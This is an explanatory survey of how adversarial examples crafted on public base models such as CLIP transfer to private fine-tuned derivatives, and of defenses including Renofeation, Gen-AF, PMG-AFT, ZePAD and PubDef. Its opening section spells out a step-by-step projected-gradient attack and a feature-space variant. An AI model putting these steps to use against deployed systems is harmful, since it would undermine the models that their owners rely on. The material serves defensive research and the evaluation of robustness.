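# Defenses that separate a fine-tuned model from its public base model

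## How a public base model is used to attack its fine-tuned derivative

Fine-tuning means further training a neural network, already trained on a large general dataset, on a smaller dataset for a particular job. Few organizations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most start from an openly released one. Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, are common choices. The openly released model is the public base, and the private model fine-tuned from it is the derivative.

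Keeping the derivative private gives less protection than it seems to. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a model errs on it: a photograph with faint noise added, for instance, which a person still recognizes and the model misclassifies. The most direct way to make one requires the model's weights. The attacker does not have the derivative's weights, but can download the base's, craft adversarial examples there and apply them unchanged to the derivative. This is the base-surrogate attack. (A surrogate is any model that the attacker holds in full and uses to craft adversarial examples for another model. Adversarial transfer is the success of those examples on the other model.)

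Defenders have tried several ways to separate the derivative from its base. Some methods replace the inherited weights or train the derivative on adversarial examples. Others penalize its resemblance to the base during training, scramble its inputs with a secret key, or transform its stored weights. These measures reduce accuracy, add computation, or both, and a defender also has to check how much protection remains once an attacker knows the method and trains a copy.

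### The attack, step by step

An image classifier's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is for a given image and correct label. Its input gradient has one number for each pixel value, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

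1. The attacker downloads the public base with all its weights.
2. The attacker picks an image and a limit e, the most by which any single pixel value may change.
3. The attacker computes the base's input gradient at the current image and moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss: up where the gradient is positive, down where it is negative.
4. If a pixel value has strayed further than e from the original, or outside the valid range, the attacker sets it back to the nearest allowed value.
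5. The attacker repeats the two previous operations, often some tens or hundreds of times, and sends the final image to the derivative.

The repeated part is projected gradient descent. (It climbs the loss, so the name looks odd. It is descent on the negative of the loss, and "projected" refers to setting stray values back.) With x for the current image and a for the step size, one round is:

x ← clip(x + a × sign(base's input gradient at x))

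Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They restarted it from many random points around the same image, up to 100,000 times for some images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. An older variant takes a single step of size e.

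The base model often has no output for the derivative's task. CLIP's image encoder, for example, turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, but doesn't assign the labels that a particular company has chosen. The attacker can instead alter the image so that its features move away from those of the original. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) uses a simple version of this attack, in which projected gradient descent increases a loss equal to one minus the cosine similarity of the two feature lists. The attacker needs no labels, no data from the target and no queries. A small random change to the image at the start helps, because the similarity is at its maximum at the original image and the gradient there is zero.

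### Why the examples carry over

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually doesn't change them much. The derivative keeps using many of the same internal features, so a change to an image that disrupts those features in the base tends to disrupt them in the derivative too. Some fine-tuning methods keep the entire base model unchanged inside the derivative. LoRA freezes the base's weights and trains small additional matrices, and AdaptFormer adds small trainable modules beside the frozen layers.

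Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, tested such an attack on vision transformers, a common type of image model. They took bases pre-trained by three different methods, fine-tuned each in three ways on ten datasets, and allowed changes of up to 10 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Their attack first disturbs the features of the shallowest layer. If the average cosine similarity between the original and disturbed features does not fall below a threshold, the attack disturbs the middle and deep layers together, then concentrates on the four that changed most. On average, the derivatives misclassified 93.11 percent of test images after full fine-tuning, 95.22 percent after LoRA and 95.32 percent after AdaptFormer.

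The average error rates are close to the ceiling, so they don't show how much the fine-tuning method can matter. A model that guesses at random on a ten-class dataset is already wrong 90 percent of the time, which leaves little room for higher error rates. In the hardest case, a dataset of house numbers with a base model pre-trained by the DINO method, the error rate was 37.09 percent after full fine-tuning, 78.00 percent after LoRA and 90.28 percent after AdaptFormer. Updating all the weights therefore does seem to help, although it helped very little on most of the other datasets.

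Zheng and colleagues also tested a base model that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples. With this base, the error rate fell to well under 30 percent for fully fine-tuned derivatives and under 45 percent for those tuned with LoRA. Derivatives therefore inherit at least some of the base model's robustness, as they do its vulnerability.

The attack also works on models that perform quite different tasks. In *As Firm As Their Foundations*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) crafted images using only CLIP's public encoder, with perturbations limited to 8/255, and tested them on more than 20 models for segmentation, object detection, captioning and question answering. SAN, a segmentation model, scored 54.07 on unaltered images and 6.13 under attack, on a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions where 100 is perfect. Attacking SAN with its own weights, by raising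 its training loss, lowered the score only to 7.12. An attacker with SAN's weights could also have used the more effective loss, but lacking them did not weaken the attack here. Question-answering models were less affected, keeping on average 67 percent of their normal accuracy, perhaps because they can often guess an answer from the wording of the question.

Shared weights only partly explain why these attacks work. Several of the models that Hu and colleagues attacked used a CLIP encoder with a different architecture from the attacker's, and still lost most of their accuracy. Encoders with the attacker's architecture but ordinary classification training made much worse surrogates. The models shared CLIP's type of pre-training, which seems to leave them dependent on similar fragile features. Replacing the inherited weights may therefore not remove a weakness that comes from how the field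 trains its models.

Newer work has mostly broadened the attack. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, attacked the internal structure of transformers and affected tasks from image retrieval to depth estimation. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, gave a general framework for attacks on features. Most of these attacks are untargeted, meaning they succeed if the derivative gives any wrong output. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) pursues the harder goal of making the derivative give an output the attacker chose, again using only the downloaded encoder. Outside vision, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, raised the average word error rate of fine-tuned speech recognizers from 16.4 to 92.6 percent with attacks made on their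 base models.

Papers measure attack success differently, so comparing their figures takes some care. Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on unaltered inputs, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on adversarial examples from a stated attack. Robust accuracy means very little unless the attack and its limit are given. Zheng and colleagues report error rates equal to one minus robust accuracy, which include images the derivative would have misclassified anyway. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, instead use a "fooling rate", the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target.

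### The first-order rule

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a short calculation that predicts when an attack built on a surrogate model will work on the target. It applies directly when the surrogate is the public base.

Write b for the base's input gradient at some input, d for the derivative's, and c for the change that the attacker makes. For a small change the loss is nearly a straight line, so the base's loss rises by about c · b, the dot product: multiply the two lists coordinate by coordinate and add up. The attacker wants this as large as possible while no coordinate of c exceeds e in size. Every coordinate contributes separately, so the best choice is to move each one by the full e, in the direction of b's sign. That gives c = e × sign(b). The derivative's loss also changes by about c · d, and so:

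rise in the derivative's loss ≈ e × (d · sign(b))

Only the signs of the base's gradient enter. Its size drops out.

An attacker with the derivative's own weights would use sign(d) instead of sign(b), and the rise would be e times the sum of the absolute values of d. To this approximation, no other change within the limit produces a larger rise. The white-box attack, which has full access to the target's weights and gradients, therefore serves as the upper reference point for other attacks.

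Suppose e = 0.1 and the base model's gradient is (3, −1, 2). The gradient's signs are (1, −1, 1), so the attacker adds (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) to the input. Three possible fine-tuned models respond as follows.

| Derivative's input gradient | Rise in loss, base-surrogate attack | Rise in loss, white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −2, 1), no defense | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 2, −1), turned | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, −0.4, 0.2), shrunk | 0.1 | 0.1 |

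In the undefended derivative, all three signs match the base's. The dot product is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the loss rises by 0.5, as much as it would if the attacker had the weights. A defense that turns the gradient to (2, 2, −1) changes the dot product to 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the attack now lowers the loss by 0.1. But the gradient is the same length as before, and a white-box attacker can still raise the loss by 0.5. A defense that shrinks the gradient to a fifth of its size keeps its direction, and both attackers raise the loss by 0.1.

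A turned gradient therefore protects the derivative only while the attacker lacks a better surrogate, which need not be an exact copy. A surrogate with gradient (1, 3, −2) has the right signs and produces the full 0.5, while one with gradient (1, 3, 2) gets the last sign wrong and still produces 0.3. Turning the gradient too far is also a mistake. If the defender had turned it to (−2, 2, −1), exactly opposite to the undefended gradient, the base-surrogate attack would give −0.5, but an attacker who learned of this could subtract the change instead of adding it and get 0.5 again. A turning defense can therefore do no better than a dot product near zero against an attacker who has the base model.

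Methods for turning the input gradient usually train with a divergence objective, which penalizes similarity between two models' outputs, features or input gradients. The standard method for shrinking the gradient is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains on adversarial examples, normally crafted on the model being trained. Mądry and colleagues formulated the underlying problem as choosing weights that keep the loss low after the worst allowed change to each input. By the same straight-line approximation, that worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus e times the sum of the absolute values of the input gradient's components, so training against it pushes the gradient down in every direction.

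Making a classifier less sensitive to changes in its input is difficult because it must respond to some changes to tell classes apart. Mądry and colleagues found that networks needed considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, reached 46 percent accuracy against strong white-box attacks and over 64 percent against transferred attacks. Reducing sensitivity helps against every attacker, but an attack that uses a surrogate's slightly misdirected gradient still does less harm than one that uses the real gradient.

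Demontis and colleagues tested the two factors separately on handwritten digits, training each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on a different 5,900. Within each type of classifier, the more strongly regularized version, which was held to a smoother function, had smaller input gradients and was harder to attack. Attacks transferred better from surrogates whose gradients aligned more closely with the target's. These models were small and did not share a base, so the experiment supports the rule but does not show how far fine-tuning moves d from b in a large network.

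The rule is also only an approximation, which holds for small changes or for larger ones where the loss curves little. Mądry and colleagues found successful adversarial changes that pointed against the gradient at the original image, which a linear approximation would not predict. A gradient can be small at the input and grow large a short distance away, so a defender who has measured only the gradient's size still needs to run a multi-step attack before claiming to have made the model less vulnerable.

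### What the attacker knows

How well a defense performs depends heavily on what its designers assume the attacker knows. Kerckhoffs's principle, from nineteenth-century cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even when an adversary knows everything but its key. Relying on the attacker not knowing how a defense works is called security through obscurity. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle to adversarial examples. It rejects the assumption that a defense's algorithm will stay secret, even where the attacker cannot see the model, but allows the defender to keep some limited information secret. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) cites the same principle in support of white-box testing.

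An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to defeat it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats attempting such an attack as a necessary part of proposing any defense. Against a private derivative, the obvious adaptive move is to train a same-recipe surrogate by starting from the public base and following the defender's own procedure, including the defense.

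Attackers of private derivatives fall roughly into five levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| The base only | Craft examples on the public base |
| The defense recipe and the attacker's own data | Train a same-recipe surrogate on data of a similar kind |
| The defense recipe and the target's data | Train a same-recipe surrogate that differs from the derivative only by chance and by any secret the defender holds |
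| A limited number of queries | Send inputs to the derivative and use its answers to improve the examples or choose between surrogates |
| The full weights | Run a white-box attack |

Query access isn't really a separate level, since an attacker at any of the other levels might also be able to query the target model. The number of queries matters a great deal. Arakelyan and colleagues report that attacks relying on queries alone usually need between 1,000 and 100,000 per adversarial example. Their own comparison allowed only ten, so their finding that the base-surrogate attack beat a strong query attack is less impressive than it sounds.

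Their other results are more useful. They trained 352 models from 21 public bases and ran about 20,000 transfer comparisons, varying what the attacker knew about the fine-tuning. Apart from knowing the base, it helped the attacker most to know whether the defender had tuned all the weights or only the final layers. Knowing the dataset helped second most, and knowing the number of added layers hardly mattered. Surrogates that the attacker had fine-tuned worked well against derivatives that added newly trained final layers to an unchanged base, but much less well against those where the defender had tuned all the weights.

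They also compared the base with surrogates trained by nearly the same recipe as the target. Starting from one public base, they trained two sets of models with the same datasets and settings except for batch size, and attacked one set with examples crafted on the other. On average, examples crafted on the base alone worked at least as well. The two attacks used different losses, which makes the comparison somewhat less reliable, but for an undefended derivative, knowing the recipe and data seems to help the attacker little beyond having the base. The result could be quite different with a turning defense, because the surrogate may turn the same way as the derivative while the base stays unchanged.

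## New weights and robust fine-tuning for image models: Renofeation and Gen-AF

Renofeation (2020) discards the base model's weights and trains a new network, while Gen-AF (2024) keeps the weights and trains the derivative to react less to small changes in its input. Both papers tested small image classifiers against attackers who did not know about the defense, so their results now matter mainly as early evidence about which approach protects the derivative.

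### Renofeation: new weights, imitated features

Private datasets are often small, and a network trained from scratch on one usually classifies poorly. In the experiments in *Renofeation* (2020), networks trained from scratch resisted attacks built using the public base model much better than fine-tuned ones did, but they were much less accurate. The paper's method tries to recover the accuracy without reusing the base model's weights. Its name is short for "retraining with noisy feature distillation", where distillation means training one network to reproduce another's outputs or internal features.

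The new network begins with random weights and learns from the private dataset. A second term in its loss rewards it for producing features like those of the public base on the same images. In outline:

loss = classification loss + λ × distance(new network's features, base's features)

λ sets how much the imitation counts. Imitating the base too closely would bring the vulnerability back, because two networks that compute the same features for every input also have the same input gradients, even if their weights differ. An attack on one then works on the other. Renofeation therefore adds noise to training in two ways. Spatial dropout switches off whole feature maps at random during training, so the new network never matches all of the base's features at once. Stochastic weight averaging replaces the final weights with an average of the weights from several points in training, which discourages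 a close fit to the base's peculiarities.

The resulting networks came close to ordinarily fine-tuned ones in clean accuracy and were harder to attack using the base model. *Renofeation* measures vulnerability by attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. This measure makes inaccurate models look somewhat safer than they are. Suppose one network has 50 percent clean accuracy and a 10 percent attack success rate, while another has 80 percent and 40 percent. The first network's attack success rate is a quarter of the second's, but it classifies about 45 percent of attacked images correctly, compared with about 48 percent for the second.

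The experiments tested only attacks crafted on the public base, the lowest of the five levels of attacker knowledge. They included no queries or white-box attacks. An attacker who knew the method could distill the same base into another randomly initialized network and craft examples on that. The two networks would have different starting weights but the same teacher, and the experiments did not measure how well attacks would transfer between them.

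Later work gives some indirect support for the noise. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) distilled ten public encoders on a traffic-sign dataset, using ordinary distillation, in which the student imitates the teacher's outputs. Attacks made on the original encoders still changed more than half of the distilled models' predictions on average, and accuracy on clean images fell.

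### Gen-AF: keeping the encoder and training it to resist

Zhou and colleagues tried and rejected several simple defenses, including distillation, before proposing their own. Nineteen kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur and compression, left the success rate of one attack above 40 percent even at the highest severity. Pruning had little effect until it removed at least 60 percent of the model's parameters, and by then accuracy had dropped by nearly 30 percent. Adversarial training of the final layers alone left average attack success above 50 percent, which is unsurprising because most of the network was still an exact copy of the one the attacker held.

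The remaining option was adversarial training of the whole model, which tends to destroy the features that made the public encoder useful. Gen-AF (Genetic Evolution-Nurtured Adversarial Fine-tuning) is a two-stage method meant to limit this damage.

In the first stage, the defender uses separate optimizers to train the encoder and the classifier on adversarial examples. The encoder's learning rate is 0.0001 and the classifier's is 0.005, so the new classifier can learn quickly while the encoder changes only a little. With a single optimizer for both, neither clean nor robust accuracy reached 40 percent.

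A second term in the loss, with a weight of 20, concerns how images relate to one another. For each pair of images in a batch, Gen-AF computes a number w from the cosine measure between their features, adjusts it for how close each image's nearest neighbor is, and scales it relative to the other pairs. It then does the same for the adversarial versions of the images, which gives v. The penalty for the pair is

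w × log(w / v) + (1 − w) × log((1 − w) / (1 − v))

The penalty is zero when v equals w and grows as they move apart. If w is 0.2 and the attack moves the pair so that v is 0.4, the penalty is about 0.09. An attack that shifts a cat's features toward those of dogs changes many pairs at once, so the total penalty is correspondingly larger.

This "genetic regularization" penalizes the effect of an attack on the features, so it works mainly by reducing sensitivity. Zhou and colleagues describe it as a way to preserve what the encoder inherited, but both w and v come from the model in training, not the original encoder. The low learning rate is what keeps the encoder near its starting point.

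The second stage is meant to recover clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. The defender changes the weights of one layer at a time, within a limit proportional to the layer's size, and measures how much the worst change raises the loss on adversarial examples. Layers where the loss rises little contribute little to robustness. Gen-AF takes the 20 percent of layers with the smallest rise, retrains them on unaltered images, and freezes the rest. Retraining a larger share raised clean accuracy further but generally lowered robustness.

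Zhou and colleagues tested ten self-supervised pre-training methods, each with one small ResNet-18 encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They fine-tuned the encoders for six classification tasks. The attacker always used CIFAR-10 images and could change each pixel by up to 10/255. The table gives averages over the ten ImageNet encoders, calculated from the paper's individual results. The last column is robust accuracy against AdvEncoder, the most effective of five attacks when the attacker lacks the pre-training data.

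| Task | Clean accuracy, standard training | Clean accuracy, Gen-AF | Robust accuracy, Gen-AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS10 (animals) | 63.0 | 89.4 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 71.8 | 74.3 | 62.9 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 89.1 | 99.6 | 95.3 |
| ImageNet20 (20 ImageNet classes) | 71.9 | 79.2 | 71.1 |
| STL10 (objects) | 64.0 | 67.2 | 56.9 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 71.1 | 76.7 | 60.0 |

Clean accuracy rose on every task, including by 26 points on ANIMALS10. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, so gains this large suggest that the standard models were poorly trained, rather than that the method added robustness without reducing accuracy. With the encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, however, average clean accuracy rose on three tasks and fell by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 6.7 on SVHN and 3.6 on STL10.

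Some failures also don't show up in the averages. PAP, an attack that raises the activations of an encoder's early layers, cut one Gen-AF model's accuracy on ImageNet20 from 84.40 to 14.20 percent.

All five attacks are universal, meaning the attacker computes one pattern and adds it to every image. An attacker who computes a separate change for each image, as in projected gradient descent, can always choose the universal pattern and will usually find something better. Gen-AF's robust accuracies therefore probably overstate its protection against a per-image attack with the same limit, even one computed using only the public base model.

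Another concern is that in Gen-AF's published pseudocode, the defender crafts the training examples only once, before training begins, when the encoder is still the public one. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, Gen-AF was closer to training on attacks crafted on public models, and its derivatives may have learned to resist those attacks without becoming much less sensitive to others.

This would also help to explain why Gen-AF trains quickly. On STL10, it took 20.90 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data), compared with 60.88 seconds for fine-tuning with TRADES, a standard adversarial training method that balances clean and robust accuracy.

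Zhou and colleagues tested attackers who had the base model's encoder and its pre-training data, only the encoder, or only a different public encoder. Attacks from an encoder with different pre-training data did less harm. None of the attackers knew the recipe, had the target's data, sent queries or held the derivative's weights. The defender did know the attacker's perturbation limit of 10/255, and Gen-AF best balanced clean and robust accuracy when its training examples used the same limit.

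### Anchoring robust fine-tuning to the original model

In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (CVPR 2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues presented a method that ties the derivative more directly to its base. They started from CLIP, which can classify images into categories it was never trained on by comparing an image's features with those of phrases such as "This is a photo of a dog". Adversarial fine-tuning on one dataset makes CLIP more robust but worse at this zero-shot classification.

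PMG-AFT keeps a frozen copy of the original CLIP alongside the model being trained and adds three losses with equal weight. The first is the ordinary classification loss on adversarial examples. The second penalizes differences between the two models' output probabilities on those examples. The third penalizes differences between the trained model's outputs on an adversarial image and on the unaltered version.

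The original CLIP is easy to fool, but it may still be a useful guide on adversarial examples because those examples target the model in training. As that model's input gradient becomes less aligned with CLIP's, the examples should fool CLIP less, and CLIP's answers should become a better guide.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on TinyImageNet and tested it on that dataset and 15 others, with adversarial changes to the images of at most 1/255. The table shows average accuracies. TeCoA is an earlier adversarial fine-tuning method for CLIP, and AutoAttack is a standard combination of several strong attacks. The times are for two RTX 3090 graphics cards.

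| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10-step gradient attack | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.98 | 17.38 | 1.74 | 0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 54.76 | 13.79 | not reported | 234 |
| TeCoA | 46.99 | 26.96 | 10.33 | 551 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.71 | 31.95 | 17.91 | 849 |

PMG-AFT recovered most of the clean accuracy that TeCoA had lost and was also more robust. It took 3.6 times as long as standard fine-tuning, but ten epochs still take less than two and a half hours. Protection is low in absolute terms. The model misclassified more than four in five images under AutoAttack, even with a perturbation limit one-tenth the size of Gen-AF's.

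These are white-box attacks on the fine-tuned model, a much harder test than Gen-AF's. Wang and colleagues did not test attacks transferred from the original CLIP or from a surrogate fine-tuned with the same recipe. Such attacks would probably do less damage. For most purposes, the AutoAttack figure is therefore a reasonable lower bound on robustness to them, but Gen-AF has no comparable figure.

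### A 2026 successor

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) combines the two approaches in ZePAD, the closest recent follow-up to Gen-AF. ZePAD uses three encoders. Two are different public encoders, both adversarially fine-tuned with a loss much like Gen-AF's. The defender trains the third on private data, without adversarial examples. Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD weights the classifiers' predictions by confidence. The third encoder is meant to be the most confident on ordinary images, and the other two on adversarial ones.

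ZePAD's reported results are much better than Gen-AF's. On the STL10 task, using an ImageNet encoder trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, ZePAD reached 82.07 percent clean accuracy and 73.26 percent robust accuracy against AdvEncoder, compared with 68.69 and 62.28 percent for Gen-AF. But the Gen-AF figures match those in the original Gen-AF paper, so Lei and colleagues seem to have copied them rather than retested the method.

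They also state that Gen-AF reduces clean accuracy from 81.99 to 68.69 percent. In Zhou and colleagues' tables, the first number is for an encoder pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and the second is for one pre-trained on ImageNet. The ImageNet encoder's clean accuracy was 62.81 percent after standard training, so Gen-AF raised it by about six points.

Lei and colleagues' results raise further doubt about Gen-AF's baselines. On SVHN, ZePAD averaged 94.35 percent clean accuracy with ImageNet encoders, compared with about 71 percent for Zhou and colleagues' standard models. ZePAD's third encoder was trained on SVHN images, so much of the apparent gain from robust fine-tuning may come from adapting the encoder to the task, which ordinary fine-tuning can also do.

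ZePAD runs three encoders for every prediction, so it needs roughly three times the computation. Lei and colleagues also claim that a single round of adversarial fine-tuning can serve many tasks, but reusing it across tasks lowers the protection considerably. With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy on traffic signs was 74.93 percent after fine-tuning on traffic signs and 55.00 percent after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. The undefended models scored 17.22 percent.

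In the main experiments, the attacker crafts examples on only one of the two public encoders. An attacker who knew the design could download both and attack them together. The third encoder is private but has no adversarial training, so it is safe only while the attacker lacks a similar encoder. Someone with data of the same kind could train a substitute and look for changes that make it misclassify images with high confidence, and the voting rule would then favor the attacker. Lei and colleagues ran a separate white-box test, but their main comparisons do not include a surrogate trained with the same recipe.

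### Distance from the base or low sensitivity

The main experiments in these papers were not designed to separate the effect of changing the direction of the derivative model's input gradient from the effect of shrinking it, but several side experiments help to do so.

The best evidence that difference from the base protects a model comes from ZePAD. Lei and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, using an encoder pre-trained with DINO and the ANIMALS10 task. The AdvEncoder attack changed 63.35 percent of the undefended model's predictions. It changed 38.89 percent when the system used all three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning, and 21.99 percent when adversarial fine-tuning was added. More than half of the improvement therefore came from adding encoders that the attacker had not targeted. An attacker with better surrogates could undo this part of the protection most easily.

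Moving the inherited weights farther does not seem to have the same effect. When Zhou and colleagues raised the encoder's learning rate tenfold, to 0.001, the share of predictions that the attack changed fell only from 12.71 to 11.89 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 77.84 to 56.09 percent. At 0.01, clean accuracy fell to 24.51 percent and the attack changed 31.52 percent of predictions. They did not measure how far the weights moved, and the learning rate is only a rough proxy for it, but large changes to the encoder evidently did more harm than good.

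Another of their comparisons suggests that inherited weights do little harm once a model is insensitive enough. On STL10, they used TRADES both to train a network from scratch and to fine-tune a public encoder. The network trained from scratch had 66.66 percent clean accuracy and 66.47 percent robust accuracy, and the fine-tuned one had 67.37 percent for both. The attack had almost no effect on either, even though the fine-tuned network had started from the attacker's own encoder. Standard training of the same kind of encoder gave about 82 percent clean accuracy, so this insensitivity lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points. A universal attack is a weak test, and a tailored one might have shown a difference between the two networks.

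It is hard to tell whether distance or low sensitivity protects a fine-tuned model, partly because the two tend to occur together. Wang and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning moved CLIP's weights farther from the original than standard fine-tuning did. A robust derivative may therefore be far from its base model even when distance is not what protects it.

Their test of the separate losses is more informative because it used white-box attacks, which a change in gradient direction does not stop. Adding the loss that keeps the model close to the original CLIP raised clean accuracy from 46.99 to 58.28 percent, but robust accuracy only from 26.96 to 28.44 percent. Adding the penalty on differences between adversarial and unaltered outputs then raised robust accuracy to 32.04 percent and lowered clean accuracy to 55.72 percent. So staying close to the base mainly preserved accuracy,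 while reducing sensitivity contributed more to the gain in robustness. A defender who can run adversarial training seems to have little reason to give up the base's weights.

An attacker can use adversarial training too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared surrogate image models across 36 architectures and found that adversarial examples transferred significantly better from adversarially trained models than from normally trained ones. It did not test derivatives of a shared base, but its results suggest that an attacker who copies a robust fine-tuning recipe could obtain a better surrogate than the public base. *Renofeation* and Zhou and colleagues' main experiments measure robust accuracy only against attacks made with the base, so the accuracy they report may be well above what a derivative would achieve against an attacker who had read the paper.

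## Training against attacks made on public models: PubDef

In Gen-AF's published pseudocode, the defender crafts adversarial examples on the public encoder before training changes it. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) based a whole defense, *PubDef*, on examples crafted on public models. They argued that a realistic attacker will download such models and craft examples on them, so the defender should train on examples made the same way. Training instead on worst-case examples for the defender's own model reduces accuracy on clean inputs more.

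Keeping a model's weights secret prevents white-box attacks, while rate limits, monitoring and noisy answers make query attacks harder. None of these existing defenses stops someone who crafts an image on a downloaded model and submits it once. In their slides for the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, Sitawarin and colleagues compared the layers of defense to slices of Swiss cheese, with PubDef covering the hole that the others leave.

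PubDef assumes an attacker who has full access to every public model for the target's task, but who does not know the target's training data, cannot send long series of queries and cannot train or fine-tune a model. It rules out training because suitable data may not be public, or because training may cost more than the attack is worth. Ruling out training is a strong assumption when the target is fine-tuned from a public base, because the defender usually started from that base because fine-tuning is cheap.

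PubDef's experiments use public models that do the same task as the target but are not its parents. The method was not designed specifically for derivatives, but a defender can use it with a single known base by crafting the training examples on that base.

### The game and the training loss

Sitawarin and colleagues describe the problem as a game in which the attacker tries to minimize the target model's accuracy and the defender tries to maximize it. The attacker chooses a public source model and an attack algorithm. The experiments used 24 source models and 11 algorithms for each dataset, which gives 264 possible attacks.

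In the simple version of the game, the defender trains a separate model against each attack and chooses one of them, possibly at random, to classify the image. Suppose there are two attacks, and each model is 90 percent accurate against its own attack and 50 percent accurate against the other. If the defender picks either model with equal probability, accuracy is 70 percent against either attack. When both sides played their best strategies with four real source models and one attack algorithm, projected gradient descent, average accuracy was 73.0 percent.

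In the complex version, the defender trains one model and can give it any weights. No one knows an efficient way to find the best strategies, so Sitawarin and colleagues assumed that the attacker would choose uniformly at random and trained one model against all four attacks. The model's accuracy against them was 96.3, 90.4, 94.6 and 96.0 percent. A single network can evidently learn to resist several attacks, so the defender doesn't have to guess which one the attacker will use.

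The training loss is

loss = loss on the unaltered image + p₁ × loss on attack 1 + p₂ × loss on attack 2 + …

where the p's are weights that add up to 1. The defender can keep them equal, concentrate on the attacks that currently do the most damage, or adjust them gradually during training. Picking one attack at random for each training step worked about as well as anything else on the two smaller datasets. On ImageNet, robust accuracy ranged from 57.3 to 63.0 percent depending on the variant.

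By the first-order rule, this loss penalizes the part of the target's input gradient that lines up with the signs of the source models' gradients. Training can reduce that part by turning the target's gradient away from those directions, without making the gradient smaller overall. PubDef should therefore reduce clean accuracy less than standard adversarial training does, but offer little protection against a white-box attack.

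PubDef also takes less computation than standard adversarial training, because the source models never change and the defender can craft all the examples in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues made four versions of each training image for each source model. They estimate that 50 epochs of PubDef take as much computation as 26 epochs of standard adversarial training, and 16 of those 26 are spent crafting examples that the defender can reuse. Using one version of each image instead of four lowered robust accuracy by only 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on ImageNet. PubDef adds no computation when the finished model classifies an image.

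### Choosing a few source models

Training against every public model would be expensive, so the defender picks a few to stand for the rest. Sitawarin and colleagues found that how a source model had been trained mattered most, and sorted the models into four groups:

- ordinary models
- models trained to resist adversarial changes with a limit on each pixel
- models trained to resist adversarial changes with a limit on the total size of the change
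- models trained to resist common corruptions such as noise and blur

The defender starts with the most robust model from each of the last three groups and any ordinary model. After training, the defender tests the target against attacks from all the public models. If another model in a group produces a more damaging attack than the chosen one, the defender swaps it in. CIFAR-10 needed no swaps, and CIFAR-100 and ImageNet needed one each. (Those two datasets had only three groups, because suitable public models with a total-size limit were hard to find.)

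On CIFAR-10, this choice gave 88.6 percent robust accuracy. Picking one model at random from each group gave 77.3 percent on average, and ignoring the groups gave 62.9 percent. Training on 8, 12 or all 24 source models raised robust accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

### Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack

For each dataset, Sitawarin and colleagues used 12 ordinary and 12 robust source models. They tested each target against all the attacks and reported its accuracy under the most damaging combination of source model and algorithm, which the table labels "Attacked". The adversarially trained models in the table are the most robust on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, among those with PubDef's architecture. All figures are percentages.

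| Defense | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 0.0 | 81.5 | 0.0 | 80.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 | 88.6 | 76.2 | 50.8 | 78.6 | 63.0 |

PubDef was better than adversarial training on both measures for all three datasets. It lost almost no clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lost 5.3 points on CIFAR-100, where it still misclassified about half the images under the strongest attack.

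These figures date from 2023 and cover only the public models and attacks that Sitawarin and colleagues collected. A defender using PubDef now would have to choose source models from a newer pool and test again. The figures also apply only to an attacker who uses the same source model and algorithm for every image. An attacker who could submit several versions of an image, each crafted on a different model, would succeed more often.

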